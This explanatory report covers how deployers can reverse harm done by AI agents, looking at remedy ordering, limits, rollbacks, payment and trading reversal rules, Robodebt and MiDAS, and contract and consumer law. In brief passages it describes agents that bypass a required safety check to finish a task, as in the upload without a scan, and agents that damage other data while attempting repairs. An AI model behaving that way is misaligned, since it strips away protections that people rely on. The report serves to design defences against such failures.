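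Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is NP-complete when outcomes can depend on each other in any way, so nobody knows a fast method that works for all large cases. This hardly matters to the shop, because three remedies have only six possible orders and it can calculate the cost of each.

Costs may also depend on what the shop has already done. *The Cost of Troubleshooting Cost Clusters with Inside Information* (2012) covers repairs that share the cost of opening and closing part of a device, and limits the simple rule to repairs that don't. If the shop has to take its website offline for both the correction and the reversal, doing one right after the other avoids a second interruption.

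Failed attempts can also cause harm. Some of the agents that Dokme and colleagues tested damaged other data or repeated the original mistake. Even a harmless failed correction may block the reversal, because a guard that protects later work treats an employee's failed repair the same way as a colleague's edit. The shop should therefore log each repair and undo a failed one before trying the next remedy.

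The calculation also assumes that the shop knows whether a remedy worked. If its check misses one in ten failed corrections, 3% of all cases end with wrong prices that everyone believes are right. At £5,000 each, this adds £150 to the expected cost, three times what the shop spends on the remedies themselves. With the same check, a reversal adds £25. Spending another £10 on a better check may be worth more than finding the perfect order of remedies.

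The rule minimizes the deployer's costs, but the people affected may have a legal right to a particular remedy or to remedies in a fixed order. The deployer can choose only among the orders that the law allows.

### What kind of remedy do people prefer?

Money and time are not the only things that matter to people after an agent has done harm. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li and colleagues first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. From the answers, they derived eight attributes of a good plan:

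- comprehensiveness, or how many of the harms it addresses
- focus on the main problem
- likelihood of success
- speed
- prevention of a recurrence
- avoidance of new harm
- communication with those affected
- respect for users' choices

Another 230 people rated pairs of plans on each attribute and chose the plan they would want if the harm had happened to them, producing 1,130 judgements. Each additional point for speed, on a five-point scale, raised the odds of choosing a plan by about 29%, and each point for focus by about 28%. Each point for comprehensiveness lowered the odds by about 27%. The other five attributes had no clear overall effect.

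These preferences support starting with a small, quick remedy, but they are a poor guide to when the repair is complete. Participants tended to reject thorough plans, yet a thorough plan might include checking every copy of a wrong price. The likelihood of success made no measurable difference, which is surprising because the ordering rule depends on it. Participants read descriptions of plans that a language model had written and may have found it hard to judge which would work, so this result doesn't prove that people are indifferent to failure.

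When choosing, they gave more weight to communication and respect for users' choices if the case involved mental health support, and more weight to speed if an agent was directing city traffic.

When two people independently rated 130 of the pairs, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15). Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in values. For a deployer, the choice of remedy may therefore depend on which employee is on duty. That is a good reason to agree on the order beforehand and to ask affected customers what they want when there is time.

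The researchers also built BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a simulated Linux desktop. The tasks cover five kinds of harm, including financial damage and the loss or corruption of data. In one task, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. Each starting situation appears once with a 15-step limit and once with a 50-step limit.

They compared three systems based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One attempted the recovery directly. The other two each generated ten plans and followed the best one, chosen in one system by GPT-4.1 using the eight attributes and in the other by a small model trained on the human judgements. Thirty people watched videos of the results and picked the better recovery in each pair. On a scale like the one used for chess ratings, the system using the attributes scored 75 points above the plain agent and the one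 using the trained model scored 120 points above it, which means people would be expected to prefer them to the plain agent 61% and 67% of the time, respectively.

The advantage was clearest with the 15-step limit, which suggests that comparing plans is most useful when few steps are left for a second attempt. The evidence that the trained model is better than the attributes is weaker, because an automated judge reversed their order. The ratings also measure preference, so a recovery could be preferred without having removed all the harm.

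### Limits to set in advance

The shop could set these limits for the price error:

| Limit | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Two corrections, one re-run, one reversal | Repeated failure suggests that the diagnosis is wrong |
| Money | £300 in total, including failed attempts | This covers every permitted attempt and is far below the possible loss |
| Time | No correction or re-run that would end after 15:00 | The reversal has to start by then |
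| Records touched | Only prices that the agent changed, according to the log | A faulty repair can't spread to other products |
| Approval | An employee for corrections, the manager for a reversal | A reversal can erase colleagues' work |
| Handover to a person | When any limit is reached, a reversal fails or an unlisted record changes | Further automatic attempts may make the damage worse |

The number of attempts should be limited because each failure makes it less likely that the diagnosis was right. Suppose the employee's diagnosis is right in 80% of cases, and a correction based on a right diagnosis works in 87.5% of attempts and otherwise fails because of a temporary technical problem. The first correction then succeeds 70% of the time, as before. If it fails, the chance that the diagnosis was right drops to one in three, and the same correction has a 29% chance of working the second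 time. If that fails too, a third attempt has a 5% chance.

At £20 each, the second attempt is still slightly better value than the re-run, but the third is worse value than even the reversal. *RegenHarness* can therefore forbid a robot from repeating a failed action unless it has new evidence. For the shop, this might be an error message showing that a colleague had locked the price list.

Suresh Babu and Agrawal keep separate counts for retries, replanning, replacement tools and switches to another model, as well as totals for time and cost. A failed attempt still counts, because its time and money are gone. With only one overall count, an agent could use all its attempts on one remedy. Without the totals, it could fail a few times with each remedy and still run up a large bill.

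Ordinary software should enforce these limits, since an agent that misjudges its progress may also misjudge when to stop. *CAX-Agent* (2026), which writes scripts for engineering simulations, puts the retry limit outside the language model. In one setting, if the model tries to stop after a failed simulation, the software also makes it continue for up to three more rounds. This works for a simulation, which can fail without consequences, but a deployer shouldn't force an agent to keep trying after a failed payment.

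A limit on spending doesn't prevent an agent from taking a dangerous shortcut. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a file and check its authorization before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent might complete the task by using another scanner, which keeps the protection, or by uploading the file without an equivalent check, which removes it. Any check that applied to the original action should therefore apply to the remedy too. If the shop requires a manager's approval for discounts above 30%, a repair that sets such a discount needs that approval as well.

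A remedy should also stop when it has succeeded. *Sentry* (2026) has a separate checker decide whether an intervention fixed the failure that triggered it, regardless of how the whole task went. The failure counts as unresolved if the same behaviour continues, the agent drifts further from the task, or the repair depends on unsupported assumptions. In the shop, the checker would compare each price with the approved list. A rise in sales would not count as evidence of a fix, since prices that are too low can also raise sales.

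### Pausing, escalating and rolling back

The five-plane design defines operations that a deployer can use to apply these limits. A *pause* suspends the agent until a condition is met or an optional time limit runs out. This suits a quick automatic check, such as comparing a price with the approved list. It is a poor way to wait for a person, because the agent would resume even if nobody answered before the time limit.

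To *escalate* is to send the decision to someone with more authority, usually a person, and wait for the answer. The definition includes no deadline, so the reversal window could close while the shop waits for an absent manager. However, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* allows one operation to lead to another, such as a wait that ends in a rollback when its deadline passes. The shop could ask its manager at 14:50 and, if there is no answer by 15:00, start a pre-approved restoration.

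If nobody answers, the next step should go ahead only if it can be undone. The shop can restore the old price list because it can save the current one first. It should not treat silence as permission to charge a customer or send a message.

A *rollback* returns the agent to a checkpoint and compensates for what it has done since, where compensation is possible. In this design, permission to carry out an action includes permission to compensate for it later. This avoids a delay when there is little time to compensate, but a cancellation may carry a fee, so the spending limit must still apply. If other agents have changed the same records in the meantime, the system must detect the conflict before it undoes anything.

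These operations remain largely untested in practice. The component that makes the decisions has been built and measured, but a test of the whole system with a live agent was left for later work. A deployer should try out its own pauses, escalations and rollbacks on copies of real cases, including one in which the manager doesn't answer.

The design also sorts actions before they run into those the deployer can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group. After a faulty action, the deployer can make a similar distinction for each effect and choose a remedy accordingly:

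| Effect | Start with | If that fails | Stop and hand over to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, with enough time for a smaller remedy | The remedy with the highest success probability for its cost, usually a correction | The next remedy in that order, while there is still time to reverse | When a limit is reached or a reversal fails |
| Reversible, but the window is closing or the harm is growing | A hold that keeps the window open, or else full reversal | A correction based on independent information | After one failed reversal |
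| Partly reversible | The part with the shortest window, then the other parts that can be restored or compensated | Another form of compensation, if it costs less than the loss it would prevent | Before any payment or message to an outsider, and to decide what to do about the residue |
| Irreversible | Containing further harm, with no attempt to undo the effect | Further containment, such as asking recipients to delete the data | Immediately, so that the person can decide whom to tell and what to offer them |

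## How do payments, securities markets and public benefits reverse automated errors?

Payment systems, stock exchanges and benefit agencies reversed automated errors long before AI agents existed. They usually limit reversals by time, by the size of the error or the amount returned, and by who has authority to decide. A deployer whose agent moves money has to work within these limits, because banks and card networks apply their own rules regardless of the deployer's plans.

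### Card chargebacks and Regulation E

A *chargeback* returns a card payment through the banks, whether or not the merchant agrees to refund it. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card. If that bank accepts the claim, it credits the cardholder and collects the money from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence, such as proof of delivery, and the card network decides cases that the banks cannot settle.

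Regulation E is the US rule on electronic transfers to and from consumers' accounts. A consumer must report an error within 60 days of the bank sending the first statement that shows it. The bank then normally has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the account within those ten days, so that the consumer has the money during the investigation. The 45-day limit rises to 90 days for new accounts, debit card purchases in shops and transfers started abroad. Once the bank finds an error, it has one business day to correct it.

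The amounts depend on the type of payment and often on how quickly the customer reports the problem:

| Payment | Time to complain | Limit on the amount |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer transfer (Regulation E) | 60 days from the statement | After a card theft, the customer bears up to $50 if they report it within two business days of learning of it, and up to $500 if they report it later. There is no limit for transfers after the 60 days that a report would have prevented |
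| US credit card (Regulation Z) | 60 days from the statement for a billing error | The customer bears up to $50 of unauthorised use |
| Visa card dispute | Usually 120 days | The disputed amount |
| UK payment the customer did not authorise | 13 months | The customer usually bears up to £35 |
| UK bank transfer that a fraudster tricked the customer into making | 13 months | The customer gets back up to £85,000, less an excess of up to £100 |

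None of these routes would recover the shop's £480 refund, because they protect people who paid, mainly consumers, and here the shop's own agent requested the payment. For US business payments, Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even when nobody authorised it. If the agent had instead charged a customer £480 for a £48 item, the mistake would have been easier to reverse, because the customer could have disputed the charge.

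### Instant payments

Instant payment systems provide no general right to reverse a payment. In FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's system, a payment is final once the recipient's bank has accepted it. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient's bank does not have to return it.

Consumers keep their rights against their own bank even when a payment is final between banks. Regulation E also covers instant transfers from consumer accounts, so a bank that cannot retrieve a payment may still have to credit its customer from its own funds and bear the loss itself.

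Because these payments are so hard to reverse, some protection has to apply before they are sent. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) notes that UK firms may delay certain payments by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster has tricked the customer and need time to contact the customer. The rule does not cover an agent that enters the wrong amount by mistake, so a deployer would have to build its own delay for such errors.

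Agents can also pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website without human involvement. These payments settle instantly, and neither the buyer nor the seller has a right to reverse them. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens or reverse transfers, but most do so only at the request of a government or law enforcement agency. If a deployer lets its agent choose how to pay, the agent's choice can therefore determine whether a mistake can be disputed.

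### When an agent buys something its user did not ask for

FBT Gibbons illustrates a gap in Regulation E with an example in which a consumer asks an agent to buy a replacement filter, and the agent buys the wrong one at twice the price. The rule divides transfers into authorised and unauthorised ones, but the consumer gave the agent access to the account and disputes only what it did with that access.

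Goodwin reads the rule as presuming that such a transfer is authorised, even if the agent exceeded what the consumer intended. The presumption no longer applies if the consumer has told the bank that the agent may no longer make payments. Anyone who stops a faulty agent should therefore notify the bank as well as withdrawing the agent's credentials.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) concludes that consumers would have no right to dispute an agent's purchases under Regulation E, wherever the mistake occurred, and recommends that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) update the regulation. This conclusion goes slightly too far, because an incorrect transfer by the bank itself is still an error under the rule. If the agent ordered a payment of $48 and the bank sent $480, the consumer could dispute the transfer. The paper's broader reading of the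 rule is also untested. Chargeflow (2026), which sells chargeback services to merchants, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

Credit card holders have more grounds to dispute a charge. Goodwin notes that authority under Regulation Z can be implied or apparent, which arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But a cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. In practice, the merchant then bears the loss, even if it delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

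Card networks have started to write rules for AI agents. Visa released its framework on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons compared the two networks, though Mastercard had separate programmes for agents.

Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) describes the 24 October 2026 edition of Visa's rules. A registered agent provider must keep an agent's purchases within criteria set by the cardholder, yet the cardholder is responsible for whatever the provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. The edition contains no separate procedure for agent disputes and does not explain how a bank should weigh this responsibility when a cardholder complains. An agent that buys outside its criteria therefore puts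 its provider in breach of the rules, but the breach does not by itself get the cardholder's money back.

In April 2026 American Express announced that it would in future protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The agent must be registered and must have sent the company a verified record of what the customer wanted to buy. The announcement does not cover how the company will treat merchants. There was little experience with agent purchases at the time. Fortune (2026) quotes Luke Gebb, an American Express executive, as saying that there had probably been as many press releases about them as transactions.

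For a consumer whose agent bought the wrong item, the position in 2026 depends largely on the method of payment:

| How the agent paid | Can the consumer dispute the purchase? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| US bank transfer | Doubtful, because the consumer gave the agent access | The consumer |
| US credit card | Yes, if the consumer did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed | The merchant |
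| American Express card, through a registered agent | In future, under the promised protection | Someone other than the consumer, but the company has not specified whether merchants will pay |
| Stablecoin | Only if the seller or the platform agrees | The consumer |

The UK has not yet decided whether to update its rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments to account for agents. HM Treasury opened a consultation on the question in July 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates payment firms, had announced in March that it would consider new rules, as Payment Expert (2026) reported. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, expects disputes to depend on whether a payment exceeded the payer's authority, either because the agent made something up or because it pursued its goal too far.

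Under any rule, someone has to prove what the user asked for. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* gives the example of an agent that is told to spend "under $500 at travel merchants" and books the wrong flight. The account is valid, the price is within the limit and the merchant processes the payment correctly. An order confirmation shows which flight the agent bought, but not how it understood the request. A deployer therefore needs to keep the original instruction with the payment record.

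### Cancelling trades on a stock exchange

US stock exchanges can cancel a trade that is *clearly erroneous*, meaning that its price, size or another term was obviously wrong. A firm normally has to ask for this within 30 minutes. An exchange official then compares the trade's price with a reference price, usually that of the last trade before the error. Outside regular trading hours, the difference generally has to be at least 20% for stocks priced up to $25, 10% for those up to $50, and 6% for those above $50.

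The short deadline protects later trades. A buyer may resell the shares within seconds, so more trades depend on the faulty one with each hour that passes. The size threshold prevents traders from using the procedure to get out of ordinary bad trades. The exchange, rather than the firm that lost money, makes the decision.

On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, partly because automated traders withdrew from the market. Some shares sold for one cent and others for $100,000. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at prices more than 60% away from the reference price. The decision covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities.

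For a share that had traded at $40, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $15, which was 62.5% too low, but let a sale at $17 stand, which was 57.5% too low. The seller at $17 lost $23 a share. Cancellation could also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. A trader might have bought 100 shares at $15 and sold them at $38 a few minutes later, for a profit of $2,300. If the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the trader would have sold 100 shares they did not own, and buying them at $40 would turn the profit into a loss of $200.

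When the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated the crash, many of the traders they interviewed objected that the exchanges had chosen the 60% threshold by an opaque process. Uncertainty about which trades will survive can make traders withdraw from a falling market. In September 2010 the exchanges adopted thresholds fixed in advance, including 30% for events that affected 20 or more stocks.

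The exchanges later came to rely mainly on preventing bad trades rather than reversing them. During regular hours, price bands now block trades too far from recent prices. Since 2022, the exchanges have reviewed trades from those hours only in limited cases, such as when a technical fault let a trade through outside the bands. For a shop's agent, the equivalent would be a payment system that refuses any refund above the price of the returned item.

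### Quoine v B2C2

An exchange can cancel trades because its members agreed beforehand to give it that power. *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, shows what can happen without that agreement. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set prices automatically.

In April 2017 Quoine failed to update part of its system after changing some passwords. Its software could no longer collect prices from other markets, so most orders disappeared from the platform. Two other customers had borrowed money to trade. The platform calculated that their collateral was too low and automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, for them at the best price still on offer.

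B2C2 made that offer. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the software lacked market data, while the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine's chief technology officer noticed the trades the next day and reversed them.

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible, so the reversal was a breach of contract unless the law of mistake made the trades void. Quoine argued that the two customers would never knowingly have agreed to such a price. The court held that the outcome depended on whether B2C2 had known of their mistake. The software followed fixed instructions and had no knowledge of its own, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades. He had chosen the price in case the market failed, but had not expected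 anyone to trade in the mistaken belief that it was the market price.

Four of the five judges found Quoine in breach of contract. Lord Mance dissented because he thought any reasonable trader who had seen the trades would immediately have recognised a fundamental error. B2C2 did not get the bitcoin back because the price had risen so sharply that the trial judge thought damages were a fairer remedy.

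The majority's reasoning is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, which can set a price that no programmer considered. A deployer that wants the right to cancel its agent's obviously mistaken deals should state in its terms what counts as an obvious error, how soon it must act and who decides. Consumer law may still restrict such a clause.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

Benefit agencies have the power to correct their decisions, but one faulty rule can affect hundreds of thousands of people who do not know that anything is wrong.

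From 2015 to 2019 Australia's government used a scheme called Robodebt to look for overpaid benefits. Its software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If they had correctly claimed benefits while out of work, the calculation could produce a debt. They then had to prove to the agency that they did not owe the money.

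In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It searched its records for debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging and, in May 2020, announced that it would refund them in full. People did not have to apply, and the government did not work out what each person might really have owed. The announcement covered 470,000 debts and A$721 million in refunds. By the time of a 2021 court settlement, the government acknowledged having collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people.

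Refunding everyone probably returned some money that people had owed, but it was much quicker than recalculating each debt from old payslips. A blanket refund makes sense when the method is unlawful, but it would be a poor remedy if an agent had handled most of its cases correctly.

Michigan reviewed individual cases from MiDAS, its unemployment benefits system, which began accusing claimants of fraud in 2013, often without any human involvement. People found guilty had to repay their benefits with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take money from their wages and tax refunds. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but the agency sent many notices to online accounts they no longer used. The deadline could therefore pass before people knew about the decision, leaving errors uncorrected.

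The agency stopped the fully automated decisions in 2015 and finished reviewing past cases in 2017:

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases reviewed | Findings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 fraud findings were wrong, and the agency returned about $21 million. Findings that involved staff had a lower error rate than those that did not, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Nearly half of the findings involving staff were still false, so staff involvement does not prove that anyone checked the result.

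Repayment could not undo all the harm in either case. Some people in Michigan had gone bankrupt or lost their homes. Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Years later, both governments also agreed to pay compensation for harm they could not reverse. Australia agreed to pay A$112 million in a 2021 settlement and a further A$475 million in 2025, and Michigan agreed to pay $20 million in 2022.

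### Shared rollback infrastructure for agents

Chan and colleagues propose *rollback infrastructure* for AI agents, meaning shared systems that can void or undo agents' actions and let people request this. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and social media companies already take down content. The proposal would make such tools easier to access, prepare them for many more requests, and extend them to areas that have none.

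Chan and colleagues see two uses for reversal besides undoing the mistakes of malfunctioning or hijacked agents. The operator of a messaging channel between agents could withdraw a harmful message that spreads from one agent to the next. Two users could also let their agents trade on the condition that an independent party will reverse the deal if it finds that one agent manipulated the other. Quoine lacked this kind of right to reverse, which both sides accept before the trade.

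Chan and colleagues expect rollbacks to be useful even if few organisations adopt them. This seems right for a deployer's own records, but reversing a payment or booking needs the cooperation of whoever received the money or took the booking. Merchants may resist, because they cannot predict demand if customers cancel orders at widely varying rates. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could intervene if the benefits are large enough, as the US did when it gave consumers the legal right to dispute fraudulent card payments.

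The main objection is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for mistakes. People already have a reason to misuse chargebacks. Goodwin warns that a consumer who merely dislikes an agent's choice may describe it as a failed delivery, leaving the merchant with the loss.

Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from insurance by charging premiums, deductibles (a fixed amount per claim) or co-payments (a share of each loss). An invented example shows how these differ. A shop's agent makes 50 wrong refunds a year that cost £100 each. A £3,000 check would prevent 40 of them:

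| Who pays for the wrong refunds | Shop's yearly cost without the check | Shop's yearly cost with the check |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | £5,000 | £4,000 |
| A free rollback service | £0 | £3,000 |
| A rollback service with a flat premium of £1,000 | £1,000 | £4,000 |
| A rollback service with a deductible of £80 per refund | £4,000 | £3,800 |

If the shop bears its own losses, it buys the check. A free service removes the reason to do so, and a flat premium does not restore it, because the shop pays the same however many mistakes its agent makes. A deductible above £75 gives the shop a reason to buy the check, which then saves it more than it costs. A premium that rises with the number of past errors could have the same effect. Chan and colleagues also ask whether access to rollbacks could depend on how reliable an agent is.

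The charge has to fall on whoever can prevent the error. Card networks already monitor merchants with many disputes. Chargeflow reports that in several regions, Visa's programme applies to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud and dispute records a month and a ratio of such records to transactions of at least 1.5%. Disputes over agents' purchases count towards that ratio, but no card rule makes the agent's provider liable for them. A merchant can therefore face penalties for another company's faulty agent, and that company has less reason to improve it.

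The charge should not fall on the people harmed either. A £75 deductible would have discouraged many Robodebt victims from reclaiming a small debt, although they could have done nothing to prevent the error. A cap on what the service pays for each error would put the cost of the largest mistakes back on the deployer, which can limit how much its agent may spend. The cap should not reduce what the affected person gets back. A fixed deadline for ordinary reversals would also meet part of the merchants' objection, because they would know when a sale was safe from reversal. For errors that people cannot see, the period should start only when they learn of them.

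## What can customers and affected people demand?

What someone can demand after a faulty action depends on their connection to the deployer. The deployer may have a claim against the *vendor* (the company that supplied the agent), and their contract largely determines how much the deployer can recover. Customers have a contract with the deployer and, if they are consumers, legal rights that the contract generally cannot take away. People who never dealt with the agent usually have no contract to rely on, so their claims rest on general law, such as negligence and data protection.

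### What the vendor owes the deployer

A software contract often limits the vendor's duty after a fault to repairing the software, performing the service again or refunding the fee. After the £480 refund, such a clause might entitle the shop to a repaired agent or a month's subscription back, but it would not cover the £432 if the customer has already spent it.

Other clauses narrow the claim further. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that vendors typically supply software "as is", without promising that it is accurate or fit for its purpose. Contracts commonly exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and cap the vendor's total liability at the fees the deployer has paid. An *indemnity*, a promise to cover claims by outsiders, usually deals with copyright and similar rights, and rarely covers claims that arise because an agent sent wrong orders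 to suppliers or misinformed customers.

Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI*, written from a UK perspective, adds that the cap is often 100% of a year's fees. Vendors usually promise only reasonable care or good industry practice, so a vendor that developed and tested its agent carefully has kept that promise even if the agent makes a mistake. The deployer also has to prove that a failing by the vendor caused the mistake, which is difficult when an agent may respond differently to the same request next time.

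Suppose the shop pays £6,000 a year for its agent, and the agent sets wrong prices on a busy weekend. With invented losses, the usual terms would work out like this:

| Loss | Amount | What the vendor might owe |
|---|---|---|
| Profit lost on the underpriced sales | £50,000 | Nothing, because the contract excludes lost profits |
| Compensation to customers whose orders the shop cancelled | £2,000 | Nothing, because the indemnity covers only copyright claims |
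| Employees' time to correct the prices | £3,000 | Up to £3,000, if the shop proves a breach |
| Total | £55,000 | At most £3,000 |

Raising the cap to £30,000 would not help the shop, because the exclusions already keep its claim below the old cap. If the exclusions were removed but the cap stayed the same, the shop could recover at most £6,000. It would have to negotiate both changes to recover £30,000. Clifford Chance and Bristows describe these terms from their experience advising businesses and give no count of contracts, so a particular vendor's terms may be better.

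### When a limited remedy fails

US law restricts some of these clauses. Section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model set of commercial rules that the states have enacted with variations, covers agreed limits on remedies. New York's version, *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy* (New York State Senate), allows a contract to limit the buyer to returning the goods for a refund or having them repaired or replaced. But the buyer can still choose the ordinary remedies unless the contract expressly makes the limited one exclusive. The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes makes the same point in a comment on Kansas's version.

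Under *UCC § 2-719. Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*, as reproduced by FindLaw, a buyer is no longer limited to an exclusive remedy if circumstances cause it to "fail of its essential purpose". For example, a contract may allow the buyer only to have faulty software repaired. If the software still misplaces decimal points after three months of repairs, the buyer does not have the working product the clause was meant to provide, and a court could allow ordinary remedies, including damages.

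The buyer may still be unable to recover its largest losses, because Section 2-719 also lets a contract exclude *consequential damages*, which cover losses that follow from the fault, such as lost profits. The exclusion is invalid if it is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, but the section does not presume this when the loss is purely commercial. FindLaw's *Protecting Consequential Damages Waivers In Software License Agreements*, an older article for practitioners, reports that courts disagree on whether the exclusion still applies when the exclusive remedy has failed. If it does, the buyer may recover the difference between what the software was worth and what it should have been worth, but not lost profits.

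Section 2-719 belongs to the part of the UCC on sales of goods. The same article states that the code applies to most commercial software licences, but many deployers now use an agent that runs on the vendor's computers. A court may well treat that as a service, in which case the section would not directly apply.

### Terms worth negotiating

A deployer is more likely to win a promise about the vendor's own conduct than a guarantee that the agent will not make mistakes. *Agentic AI contracts*, written by the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers after the PocketOS deletion, suggests that a vendor might accept liability for failing to monitor and test the agent or to keep recent backups. It also recommends requiring the vendor to roll back any update it installs without approval. A breach of such a duty is easier to prove because the deployer can check, for example, whether a recent backup exists.

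The contract also determines whether the deployer can carry out a remedy. Clifford Chance warns that older software contracts may not give the deployer the right to see the agent's logs, override the agent or get the vendor's help with an investigation. For the shop, a right to logs within an hour could be worth more than a higher cap, since there may be little time to cancel a payment.

Bargaining power limits what a deployer can get. Lander & Rogers expect smaller developers to be more flexible than large ones, but smaller developers often build on another company's model. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, found that many model providers make the companies that build on their models cover certain claims without a cap. A small developer that accepts liability to the deployer may therefore be unable to recover anything from the model provider, and may not have the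 money to pay.

### Consumers in the EU and the UK

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) sets an order of remedies for digital content and digital services that a trader supplies to a consumer for money or, in many cases, for personal data. A subscription to a personal AI assistant is a clear example. The directive excludes other kinds of service even if the trader uses digital tools to provide them, so it does not cover every business that uses an agent internally.

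The UK's *Consumer Rights Act 2015* has a separate set of rules for services, including those that have nothing digital about them. The two laws compare as follows:

| | EU directive | UK rules for services |
|---|---|---|
| First remedy | The trader brings the service into line with the contract | The trader performs the service again, as far as necessary |
| Conditions | Free, within a reasonable time and without significant inconvenience | The same |
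| Next remedy | A price reduction, or an end to the contract if the fault is not minor | A price reduction, up to the full price |
| When the consumer can skip the first remedy | It is impossible or disproportionately expensive, the trader will not provide it properly, or the fault is serious enough | It is impossible, or the only breach is that the service was late or that information unrelated to the service itself was wrong |

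Under both laws, the consumer can also move on to the next remedy if the trader takes too long or causes significant inconvenience. The EU directive also allows this if a fault appears despite the trader's attempt to fix it. A deployer that has planned two corrections and a re-run may therefore lose its right to make the later attempts if the first fails.

Suppose a company charges a UK consumer £80 to find and book a hotel, and its agent books the wrong week because nobody checked the dates. The consumer can require the company to book the right week and pay any costs of doing so. If the hotel is full and no other would meet the contract, repeat performance is impossible, and the consumer can ask for some or all of the £80 back. The company must pay within 14 days of agreeing that a refund is due, by the original payment method and without charging a fee.

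That refund covers only the price of the booking service. If the consumer has also lost £200 on the unused room, they can claim it as damages. The *Consumer Rights Act 2015* preserves this and other legal remedies but does not let consumers recover the same loss twice.

The two laws also differ in what counts as a fault. Under the EU directive, that depends on the result, so a service must have the qualities a consumer can reasonably expect, given the trader's advertising. A general warning that AI makes mistakes probably doesn't lower this standard, because the consumer must be told about the specific shortcoming and expressly and separately accept it. If a fault appears during the contract for a continuous service, such as a subscription, the trader, who holds the agent's logs, must prove that the service met the standard.

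In the UK, a consumer's remedies for a faulty service depend largely on whether the trader used reasonable care and skill, according to the official notes to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*. One wrong booking does not prove carelessness, although a failure to check dates might. The consumer has a stronger case if the trader made a specific promise about the service, because that promise can become part of the contract.

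Different rules apply in the UK if the product counts as digital content, such as an assistant that runs on the consumer's own computer. The remedies then include repair, replacement and a price reduction, but no final right to reject the product, according to Willett's *Remedies in the Consumer Rights Act 2015*.

Neither order of remedies fits the shop's £480 refund well, because the customer bought a physical item and received too much money. If the agent had refunded £4.80 instead, the customer could demand the missing £43.20, because the shop owed it. These laws also protect only consumers, so a business customer depends mainly on its contract.

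### When an agent makes a contract by mistake

An agent can usually bind the person or company it acts for. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law that every state has adopted except New York, which has its own law. Section 14 of UETA allows agents to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* concludes that the user is responsible by default. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, a party under Australian law also cannot escape a contract solely because nobody reviewed what the software did.

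The clearest of the exceptions for errors in Section 10 of UETA protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's agent. If a customer types 100 mugs instead of 10 and the shop's agent provides no chance to prevent or correct the error, the customer can cancel the contract. They must notify the shop promptly and follow its reasonable instructions for returning the mugs, and they must not have used or benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms, so it has good reason to show customers a summary of the order before accepting it.

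It is less clear whether the section helps a user whose own agent made the mistake. Proskauer gives the example of a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food and gets 101 two-packs. Stern and Greenwood believe users can reverse such purchases if their agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, though they call the legal consequences "largely untested". The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets the section similarly.

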